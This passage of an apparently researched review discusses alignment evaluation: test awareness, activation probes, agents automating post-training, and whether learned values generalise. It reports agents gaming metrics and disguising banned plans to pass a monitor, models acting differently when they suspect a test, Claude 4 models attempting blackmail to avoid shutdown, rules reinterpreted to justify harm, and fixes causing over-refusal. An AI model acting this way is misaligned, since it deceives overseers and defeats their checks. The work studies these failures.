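These results suggest that what a model thinks a test rewards often affects its behaviour more than whether it has recognised the test. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always slightly worse than the score suggests. This also makes GPT-6 Astra's clean record on the test based on the Hugging Face incident hard to interpret, since Astra may have learned to respect limits or may have recognised the opportunity as a trap.

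Test awareness also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a frontier model and a newly post-trained one each fail in 5% of rare situations when they believe the situation is real, and in 1% when they suspect a test. If the frontier model recognises 80% of the test scenarios and the new one 40%, their measured failure rates would be 1.8% and 3.4%. The new model would look almost twice as bad, although both would fail equally often in real use. With other numbers, a worse new model could appear to match the frontier one.

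### Probes of internal activations

A tester who can read a model's activations can use a probe as a second kind of held-out check. A probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a score for some property, such as whether the model treats a prompt as a test. If the score suggests that it does, the tester has reason to discount the model's good behaviour on that prompt.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built such probes for six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts, where one prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. From these pairs they derived a direction in the activations, as Angell and colleagues did for refusal. They then scored new prompts by how far their activations lie along that direction.

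They then tested whether the score could separate ordinary chats from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. For every model, at least one layer had an AUROC above 0.7. That is well above chance for a probe derived from 16 pairs, but the probe is still a weak detector. At an AUROC of 0.7, if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags half the MASK questions would also flag about 23% of the ordinary chats.

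The probes' performance also varied by layer. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the score ranked pairs of examples in the wrong order more often than not. In Nemotron, the signal at the last token was strong in the earliest layers and then dropped to about chance. Picking the best of dozens of layers is a form of selection, and a tester can't assume that the same layer will work on other prompts. Chats and MASK questions also differ in style and subject, so a probe could separate them partly by features unrelated to testing.

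Heidari and colleagues found that the probes' scores barely matched what the models wrote. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to MASK questions showed no sign that it knew it was being tested, and the correlation between the probe's score and the model's comments stayed below 0.19. For four of the six models, a random direction did better than the probe. Yet pushing the activations toward the "test" side made some models mention tests more often, so the direction has some connection with what they write. A low probe score and a transcript that doesn't mention testing are therefore both weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed a test, and neither confirms the other very well.

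The base versions of the two Olmo models already separated test prompts from ordinary ones to some degree. Training on example answers made the separation clearer, and later training stages left it about the same.

A probe is a held-out check only while the developer keeps it out of training. If the developer rewards the model for scoring low on the probe, the model may learn to produce activations that score low while still treating the situation as a test. Outsiders can't use probes on a closed frontier model.

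### Making tests and use harder to tell apart

The most common response is to make tests more realistic, with believable files and tools that respond as real ones would. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes conversations from recent use and has the new model write the next reply, partly to make it less likely to notice the test. Realism can't fully prevent this, because models sometimes mention tests even in real work, for example when a tool returns an unexpected error. Kissane and colleagues also gave an auditor real codebases and found that a more convincing audit doesn't necessarily change how often models cheat.

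Developers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. When Anthropic did this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's activations, the model cooperated somewhat more often with harmful instructions and misuse, with little effect on other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than ordinary tests indicate. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users, and the results from the suppressed version would be the misleading ones.

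Developers can instead accept that models will recognise tests, and train them to behave the same way regardless. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, and says it is prudent to act as if the consequences may be real. To check for this, a tester can run matched scenarios that differ only in how much they look like a test, and report the difference in failure rates. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of that difference for Mythos 5.2. To claim parity between two models, a tester would need the estimate for both.

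Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, suggests removing details of specific tests and oversight methods from pre-training data. This could make tests harder for models to recognise, but the argument is mostly conceptual so far, and this filtering would not help a group that starts from someone else's pre-trained model.

Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, consider the harder case of a model that behaves well unless it is certain that it is in real use. Such a model doesn't need to recognise tests, because it would pass any test that left it in doubt. They propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never certain. This might deter misconduct, but it would not show a tester what the model would do if it became certain.

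## An experiment that came close to a released frontier model

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, is the most direct test so far of whether post-training can match a frontier model. In the study, AI agents invented post-training methods, first for small open-weight models and then for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained checkpoint came close to the released Opus 4.8 on an automated alignment audit. This result is more striking than the small-model results but less well supported, because the Opus experiment had only one tier of tests and the small-model experiments had three.

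### How the agents worked

Chen and colleagues chose ten common alignment failures. For each one, they picked an open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve, and usually three to five benchmarks that measured the failure in different ways. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then looked for a training method that would fix it:

1. Five agents worked on the same failure in parallel, starting from a survey of earlier research that other agents had compiled.
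2. Each agent proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. A monitoring model read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The method trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

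The cycle continued for up to 48 hours or until the scores levelled off, and the agents usually tried at least 150 methods per failure. They knew which benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the test questions.

For each benchmark, the program calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10%, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so agents had to raise the score on every benchmark to do well.

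A method also had to pass a capability check covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. Each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the check was fairly loose, and a drop of about 11 points could still pass as chance. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. A group that adopted these methods might get a better-behaved model that is noticeably worse at doing what users ask.

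### How far the fixes carried

Each failure had a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about. The last column below comes from the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and gives the best overall score on the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | What was new in the held-out test | Gap closed |
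|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Text-adventure games | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when pressured | Different incentives to deceive | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or tool result | An agent using tools | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised by a trick | Different tricks and a different grader | 67% |
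| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it shouldn't | A different privacy law | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | Unseen text-adventure games | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Checking summaries | 40% |
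| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | False assumptions, with repeated pushback | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and used it to train a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The method still improved the model in every case, but the largest model had only 14 billion parameters.

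The held-out benchmark had influenced the choice of method, so Chen and colleagues kept a Petri audit as a final test and did not use it to make any choices. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the original models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns.

But the size of the improvement varied widely. On prompt injection, the average audit score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 10 (worst), closing 86% of the gap. On deception, it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing 28% of the gap, although the best method had closed 82% on the benchmarks. A mid-ranking deception method did just as well in the audit. At least for deception, the last part of the optimisation seems to have improved the benchmark scores without making the model more honest in unfamiliar conversations.

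All of these tests also stayed close to the original failure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose held-out benchmarks with the same mechanism and wrote the audit instructions to match. They point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that a fix for one may not fix the other. The results are good evidence that a model trained to stay honest under pressure will do so in new settings, but much weaker evidence about kinds of dishonesty that nobody included.

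Generalisation also depended on having several benchmarks. In one experiment, a team of agents optimised for a single prompt injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model got worse. It also closed 69% on the benchmark normally held out for this failure, so it would have looked like a general fix if that had been the only check.

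The result was similar for jailbreaks. Three teams each optimised for a different benchmark and improved on it, but the average change on the tests they hadn't optimised for was close to zero. Some methods raised the score by making the model refuse more often. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusals closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the most extreme case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests. A developer that wants a fix to work beyond a single benchmark therefore needs several independent tests of the failure, but often no such tests exist for a rare situation.

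### Human proposals and cheating agents

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per proposal but could not test and revise it. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting the agents from a human proposal made no clear difference.

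For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human proposals closed 20%. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage, because the first number averages the best results of several long searches and the second averages six untested proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one, and both relied on the same idea of training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. The agents' main advantage was that they could try 150 versions, at about $4 an hour per agent.

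After the runs, a monitoring model searched the logs and confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a banned plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported method.

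The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor caught. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes a run in which a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating in Chen and colleagues' study, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its written reasoning.

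### The Opus 4.8 checkpoint

In the experiment most relevant to parity, Claude Sonnet 5 did the research and an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 was trained. Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable, scoring 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 158 for Opus. Chen and colleagues chose this pairing to imitate a future in which an existing model helps align a stronger successor.

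The checkpoint had already had some supervised training on data relevant to alignment, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write new training data but could not change the training method. It optimised the checkpoint's score on a Petri audit that covered ten failures at once, rather than its scores on public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected any version that became significantly worse on one of the failures, refused more harmless requests, or showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

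In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the safety gap, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

The 2,400 examples are a very small amount of data. Chen and colleagues compare them with Tülu 3, which used about 300,000 preference comparisons, and Llama 2-Chat, which used more than 1.4 million. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that refers to the number of examples, the production procedure used about 36 million. But the checkpoint already had some alignment training, so the 2,400 examples show only how little was needed to complete it. Somebody starting from a base model would need more.

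### What 65% and 72% measure

Both percentages show how far training moved the average audit score from the starting model's level towards a perfect 1, not the share of conversations in which the model behaved well. Chen and colleagues ran similar experiments on two open-weight models. For example, GLM-4-32B's average score for sexual content fell from 5.86 to 3.25, a drop of 2.61. The largest possible drop was 4.86, so training closed 54% of the gap.

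The appendix on these audits combines the ten failures as follows:

(number of failures improved / 10) × (geometric mean of the shares closed on those failures)

If the Opus run used this formula, a score of 65% could mean that every failure improved by about 65%, or that some improved by more and others by less. Chen and colleagues give only the combined score for Opus, so the retrained checkpoint could match the released model overall and still be much worse on deception, for example.

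It is also unclear which ten failures the audit covered. Chen and colleagues describe them as the ten from the small-model experiments, but the list in the appendix they refer to adds self-harm and child safety, among others, and leaves out at least five of the original ten: power seeking, prompt injection, reward hacking, privacy violation and social bias. The difference matters for a model that works as an agent, which could do real harm by seeking power, obeying a hidden instruction or gaming its goal.

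How close the two results look depends on the comparison. The retrained checkpoint closed 65% of the gap and the released model closed 72%, so the checkpoint achieved about 90% of the released model's improvement. But the checkpoint left 35% of the gap, a quarter more than the 28% the released model left. Chen and colleagues did not say in advance how small a difference would count as equal, and they give no margin of error for either model's percentage.

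A bigger problem is that the 65% comes from the same audit whose score Sonnet 5 was optimising, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate final audit for this experiment. The result is the best of more than 50 attempts, so selection alone would make it look somewhat better than it is. The training data may also have suited this audit in particular. As far as the study shows, the released model had no such advantage, although Anthropic uses Petri to assess its models. On the small models, a fresh audit confirmed most of the improvement for prompt injection but much less of it for deception. Without a fresh audit of the two Opus models, nobody can tell whether the 65% is closer to the prompt injection result or the deception result.

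Even a fresh audit would measure rare failures poorly, because an average can hide them. In the open-weight experiments, each audit consisted of 548 conversations. A model that scored a perfect 1 in 540 of them and a disastrous 10 in the other eight would average 1.13, the same as a model that scored 1 in 476 and a slightly imperfect 2 in the other 72. Even if a model had no failures in 548 independent conversations, a failure rate of 0.5% in situations like those in the audit would still be plausible by the rule of three.

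### Failures outside the ten

The experiment also scored only ten kinds of failure, leaving out others such as political bias, an example Anthropic gives. None of the ten clearly covers an assistant's decision about whom to tell when it comes across an email about a covered-up injury. The retrained checkpoint might handle that decision as well as the released model does, or the millions of extra examples in production training might matter most in such cases.

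Chen and colleagues list "Unknown or rare alignment failures" first among the ways that automated post-training could fail. They reason that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. They also changed the study's title, replacing the claim that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures with a narrower one about "well-characterized" failures. As an example of what benchmarks can miss, the first version of the paper cites incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 548 transcripts would have had about a 1% chance of including one.

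They suggest, but do not test, three ways to make rare failures easier to work on. Researchers could train a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models, improve the methods for estimating very low failure rates, or build a tool that turns a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers use a lot of this training to improve models at programming and other long tasks, and it can reward shortcuts that conflict with earlier alignment training. If a developer trained a model on the 2,400 examples early and then on programming for months, the benefit might fade. Training on the examples last might avoid this, but such a small dataset might not undo habits the model had already learned from programming.

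In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated alignment research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues reply that their task is safer than most because they judge fixes by benchmarks chosen beforehand. This is a reasonable defence for the ten failures, but in a situation without a benchmark, somebody has to judge whether the model behaved well, and that judgement could contain errors nobody notices.

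An outside group, Chen and colleagues, had twelve agents spend a week on each of two open-weight models, with eight powerful GPUs per agent. The best acceptable versions closed 22% of the gap for GLM-4-32B and 39% for Qwen2.5-72B. One version of GLM-4-32B closed 48%, but it refused too many harmless requests. Each percentage is measured from that model's own original score, so none is directly comparable with the 65% for Opus. The experiments also did not include a frontier model for comparison. Still, the results are no reason to expect that a few thousand examples would bring an older open-weight model level with the frontier.

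### The case for optimism

The Opus result is encouraging even after these deductions. The two models came from the same line of training, which makes the comparison fairly clean. In two and a half days, a less capable model got close to the result of a full production process, even though it wasn't allowed to change the training method. That restriction may have been a serious handicap. In a small-model experiment on sycophancy, agents that could train only on example answers closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% for agents that could use any method. The experiment tested only one type of failure, with one run per condition, but it suggests that Sonnet 5 could have done better with a free choice of method.

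The kind of training that worked is also encouraging. The rules banned copying from a stronger model, and about three-quarters of the methods in the small-model experiments used the trained model's own answers. For deception, the winning method collected the model's honest answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers when someone pressed it to lie. The model could already answer honestly, and training made it do so more consistently. If frontier models can likewise already produce a good response in most unusual situations, post-training may not need an example of each one.

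Fixing one failure did not usually make another worse, as would happen if making a model less sycophantic also made it less careful about self-harm. In the two week-long experiments, 116 of 340 scored versions of GLM-4-32B and 141 of 227 versions of Qwen2.5-72B improved on all ten failures. The more common side effect was that the model refused too many harmless requests, which a developer can measure and limit.

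Speed may also help with rare failures. Once someone discovers one and builds several good tests for it, agents could try dozens of fixes within days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes similar progress in an earlier project, where agents worked on a different measurable problem, training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. They closed 97% of the performance gap between that kind of supervision and training on correct answers, for about $18,000. *Alignment is not solved*, a post on alignment researcher Jan Leike's blog, argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligent system, an automated researcher as capable as a person could too, and that current models are getting close to that level.

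On this view, a developer doesn't need to anticipate every rare situation before release, as long as it finds failures quickly, turns them into tests, and trains on enough related situations that the fix carries over to new ones. The small-model experiments support the last step when the new situation involves the same kind of failure. For a situation such as the email about the injury, the developer would be relying on broader generalization, in which the model applies values it has learned to a choice its training never covered.

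## Whether learned values carry over to unfamiliar situations

Bad behaviour can spread well beyond the situations in which a model learned it. A model fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) to write insecure code without warning the user may also start giving harmful advice and deceiving people in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) examines whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. If it can, a developer could train a model on a modest range of situations and expect it to handle an email about a covered-up injury sensibly without having seen one before.

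### Rewarding good traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm, and corrigibility (staying open to correction by people). A language model then wrote conversations with individual marking criteria, each focused on one trait and set in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering. In one conversation, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter before a VIP tour in 50 minutes. Only a firmware update can change the brightness, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. A good answer would be to look for a workaround first, or to update only a few robots that are charging, with a plan for undoing the change.

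The researchers trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, using equal amounts of computing. One copy received a standard mixture of training data, and the other received the same mixture with 5% replaced by the trait conversations. The first copy served as a baseline, so the researchers could tell whether the trait conversations or additional reinforcement learning had changed the scores.

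On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline averaged 0.406 and the trait-trained model 0.607. The researchers then ran both models on 53 independently built tests of deception, cheating, safety and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them (83%) and scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant. The trait-trained model did significantly worse on three tests.

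In a stricter experiment, all the trait conversations were about health, and the tests were about other things. The model still beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests. One test used programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 0.40 for good behaviour on this test, a large improvement on the baseline's 0.14, but it still cheated often.

Training on difficult situations was not enough by itself to produce these gains. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests. With the original reward, it improved significantly on seven.

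The trait-trained model was also less affected by a harmful instruction. When the researchers told both models to play a medical adviser who gives misleading guidance, the baseline's average score on five health and mental health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. An instruction to play a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

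Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. But refusals can't explain most of the gains, because on prompts that both models answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model might also have learned to recognise tests. To check this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 tests based on real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Its average lead on the other 37 tests must therefore have been about 11.5 points. Real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the artificial tests may have resembled the artificial training data. Either way, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

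Broad transfer is most plausible if a few underlying traits shape a model's behavior in all situations. Jagadeesh and colleagues looked for signs of such traits in the scores of OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of alignment tests. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, weak but higher than chance would produce. The largest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data. Alignment tests therefore seem to measure something in common, but a model can do well on most of them and still have a serious weakness in one kind of situation.

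### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic found a weakness of this kind in its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it is about to be shut down, and finds evidence that the person responsible is having an affair. Some models tried blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to fix this. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option an average of 22% of the time across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

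The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses the assistant behaved just as well but also explained its reasons, and training on them cut the rate to 3%. Expanding this data to about 85 million tokens lowered the rate to about 1%.

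Training on a very different dataset achieved the same result with only 3 million tokens. This dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice, so the model has no tools to use and nothing of its own at stake. For example, the user might want to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the model explains why that would be a bad idea.

The two approaches gave similar results on the staged temptations but not in an automated audit covering many other kinds of misconduct. Training on staged temptations did not reduce misconduct in the audit, even with the larger dataset, while the model trained to give advice had the best overall score. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on staged temptations, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved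 much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on staged temptations.

To make the final dataset, Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so the data's unfamiliar subject was not enough on its own to lower the rate much. This supports the view that the quality of the reasoning matters, though the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways.

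Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 failed because nearly all its alignment training consisted of chats without tools. When it was an agent in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AIs in stories. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. An AI office assistant that finds proof of a covered-up injury could also mistake it for the start of a thriller.

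They therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, the improvement from similar documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Varying that later training, for example by listing tools the model never needed, also helped.

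Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* why examples of good behaviour may not be enough. They first trained two copies of a small model on different documents about why an assistant preferred some cheeses to others. One set of documents said it liked affordable things, and the other said it liked American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those cheese preferences. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations were consistent with either value, so the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

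The same method worked on temptations like those in Anthropic's blackmail test. Training on documents explaining how a model should think about its own replacement, then on ordinary conversations that applied this guidance, cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model with 32 billion parameters and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced the rate nearly as much. The test's format was unfamiliar because the training conversations involved no tools, but the documents had covered its main subject. One of the models did as well without the documents when it was trained on enough examples of good behaviour that included written reasoning.

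Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the guidance. When given five rules without explanations, models sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. For example, a model given only a rule about protecting company information could cite it to justify deleting the email about the injury. One model reinterpreted rules this way 20% of the time. Adding many more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the original five reduced it to 2%.

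### Why two midtraining studies disagree

A model might also pick up values from descriptions of how other AIs behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Alignment Pretraining* that models learn to misbehave partly by reading about AIs that misbehave. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For one model, about 1% of the training text was artificial news articles, stories and research papers in which an AI faces a temptation and acts well.

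They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a choice of two actions. In scenarios that matched the documents, the model trained on ordinary text alone chose badly 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the added documents. In scenarios drawn from a textbook, which no document had been written to match, the rates were 40% and 6%. The difference persisted after both models went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model chose badly 34% of the time and the second 9%. This was a fairly weak test of post-training, however, because the safety examples mostly concerned users misusing a model rather than the model itself misbehaving.

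OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat this with a larger model and more realistic tests. The researchers trained one copy of a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on their documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
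|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | About the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, already pre-trained |
| Documents in the main experiment | About 5.5 billion tokens, spread through pre-training and midtraining | About 340 million tokens, after pre-training |
| Training afterwards | Example answers and preference comparisons, with some safety data | Example answers and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety data |
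| Tests | Scenarios with two options | The same scenarios, plus chats and agent tasks |

On the two-option scenarios, OpenAI's models ranked as expected, with the one trained on documents about good AIs first and the one trained on documents about bad AIs last, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. On five of seven chat tests, these two models scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the one trained on neither set of documents. On a sixth test, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have helped, however the AIs in them behaved. On agent tasks, which tested for cheating and for secretly breaking rules, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

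These results conflict less than they appear to. Both studies found an effect in the same direction on the one kind of test they shared. Tice and colleagues' model was too weak for realistic agent tasks, so nobody knows whether it would have behaved better on them. Their textbook scenarios were also less distant than they sound, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same format and about similar dilemmas.

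OpenAI's weaker result probably had more to do with the later reinforcement learning than with adding the documents late. During that reinforcement learning, all three of OpenAI's copies improved on every chat test except blackmail, and this may have masked much of the documents' effect. Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents in only the last 1% of base-model training. After post-training, that model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. That is encouraging for outside groups that can't afford to pre-train a model.

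The blackmail test was also the only chat test on which the documents about good AIs clearly beat those about bad ones. It resembles the tests on which Anthropic and Li and colleagues reported their largest gains. So the studies may all be evidence that teaching a model how an AI should respond to temptation helps in staged temptations. It is much less certain that this also stops a programming agent from cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would.

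### When training data teaches the wrong lesson

Developers may also teach lessons they didn't intend. They usually assemble post-training data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the examples in a dataset share an incidental feature, such as an unusual word or a way of phrasing questions, the model may treat that feature as the cue for the behaviour. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names the problem after these chunks of data.

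Their clearest example comes from Tülu 3, whose training data is public. About 250 examples teach the model to reject false claims in questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The questions share a format, and the right response is always to deny the claim. A model could learn from them either to check whether the person invented the thing or to say no whenever a question takes this form. Tülu 3 seems to have learned the second lesson at least partly, because it was asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod and wrongly denied that he had.

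To confirm the cause, Murray and colleagues trained new models with different numbers of these examples. Removing some of them, or adding similar questions about true inventions, made the models deny fewer true claims while still rejecting more than 90% of false ones. The problem was easy to fix once someone noticed it, but a test made up only of false inventions would have missed it, because the faulty model would have scored well.

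Murray and colleagues built a program called SURF to find such failures:

1. A researcher describes a failure in words, such as contradicting a user who is right.
2. The program draws up to five features from a long list taken from Tülu 3's training prompts. One might be that the prompt is in Russian, another that it is about cars.
3. A language model writes a prompt with all the chosen features. The program usually collects about 360 such prompts in a round.
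4. The tested model answers them, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
5. The program keeps the worst cases and favours their features in the next round.

SURF needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. It found that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked "Is 5+8=13?", responds that this is incorrect and then gives 13 as the correct answer. The error depends heavily on wording. In 20 tries each, the model always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" and never rejected "2+5=7?". In a more worrying case, a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, and Claude Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle. The insurer's customer who mentions despair while reporting a fire could get an equally misplaced reply if the model treats the message as routine paperwork.

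Because SURF searches for failures, its results don't show how common they are. But the failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and sampled each version 100 times, with average failure rates still in the tens of percent in most experiments. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts made failures in Claude models much rarer but didn't eliminate them. Testing a model without its system prompt may therefore reveal failures that users of the finished app rarely see.

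A second program, TURF, traces a failure back to the training data. Beforehand, a language model lists ten features of every training prompt and ten of every training response, and TURF groups similar prompt features. When a researcher enters a bad answer, TURF picks out the features that made it bad, finds the 1,000 closest matches among the training responses, and counts how many came from each kind of prompt.

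In one case, Tülu 3 answered a language question with computer code because formal English had become a cue for writing code. Of the 1,000 matches, 831 came from prompts with very formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate", for instance, appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

Habits like this could do harm in the input tail, where a prompt may share a surface feature with some small and unrepresentative dataset. Tülu 3 gives much shorter answers in Malay than in English. When asked in English how many planets there are, it names all eight and explains what happened to Pluto, but in Malay it gives only the number. If a model had the same habit in Faroese, the farmer might get a dose without the warning that it applies only to sheep.

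More training or a larger model doesn't reliably solve the problem. The Malay habit appeared in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some accidental habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. An outside group can use SURF on both its own model and a frontier model, but it can use TURF only where it has the training data. A group that starts from a model someone else post-trained may inherit habits whose source it can't trace.

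### Models that behave differently in different contexts

Accidental cues can also switch a model's whole way of behaving. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a simple case of this on purpose. They taught a small model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when a question carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B. Bob does the reverse. After this first stage, the model behaved roughly like a weighted mixture of the two:

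chance of an answer = w × (chance that Alice gives it) + (1 − w) × (chance that Bob gives it)

Here w was about one half. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers only on questions labelled A. Since Alice earned all the rewards, w rose to almost 1. Accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, about the same as the original model's, and accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero.

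The questions under the two labels were identical, so the model still had the ability to answer them, but training had changed which character it played. A developer that tested only A questions would have seen steady improvement.

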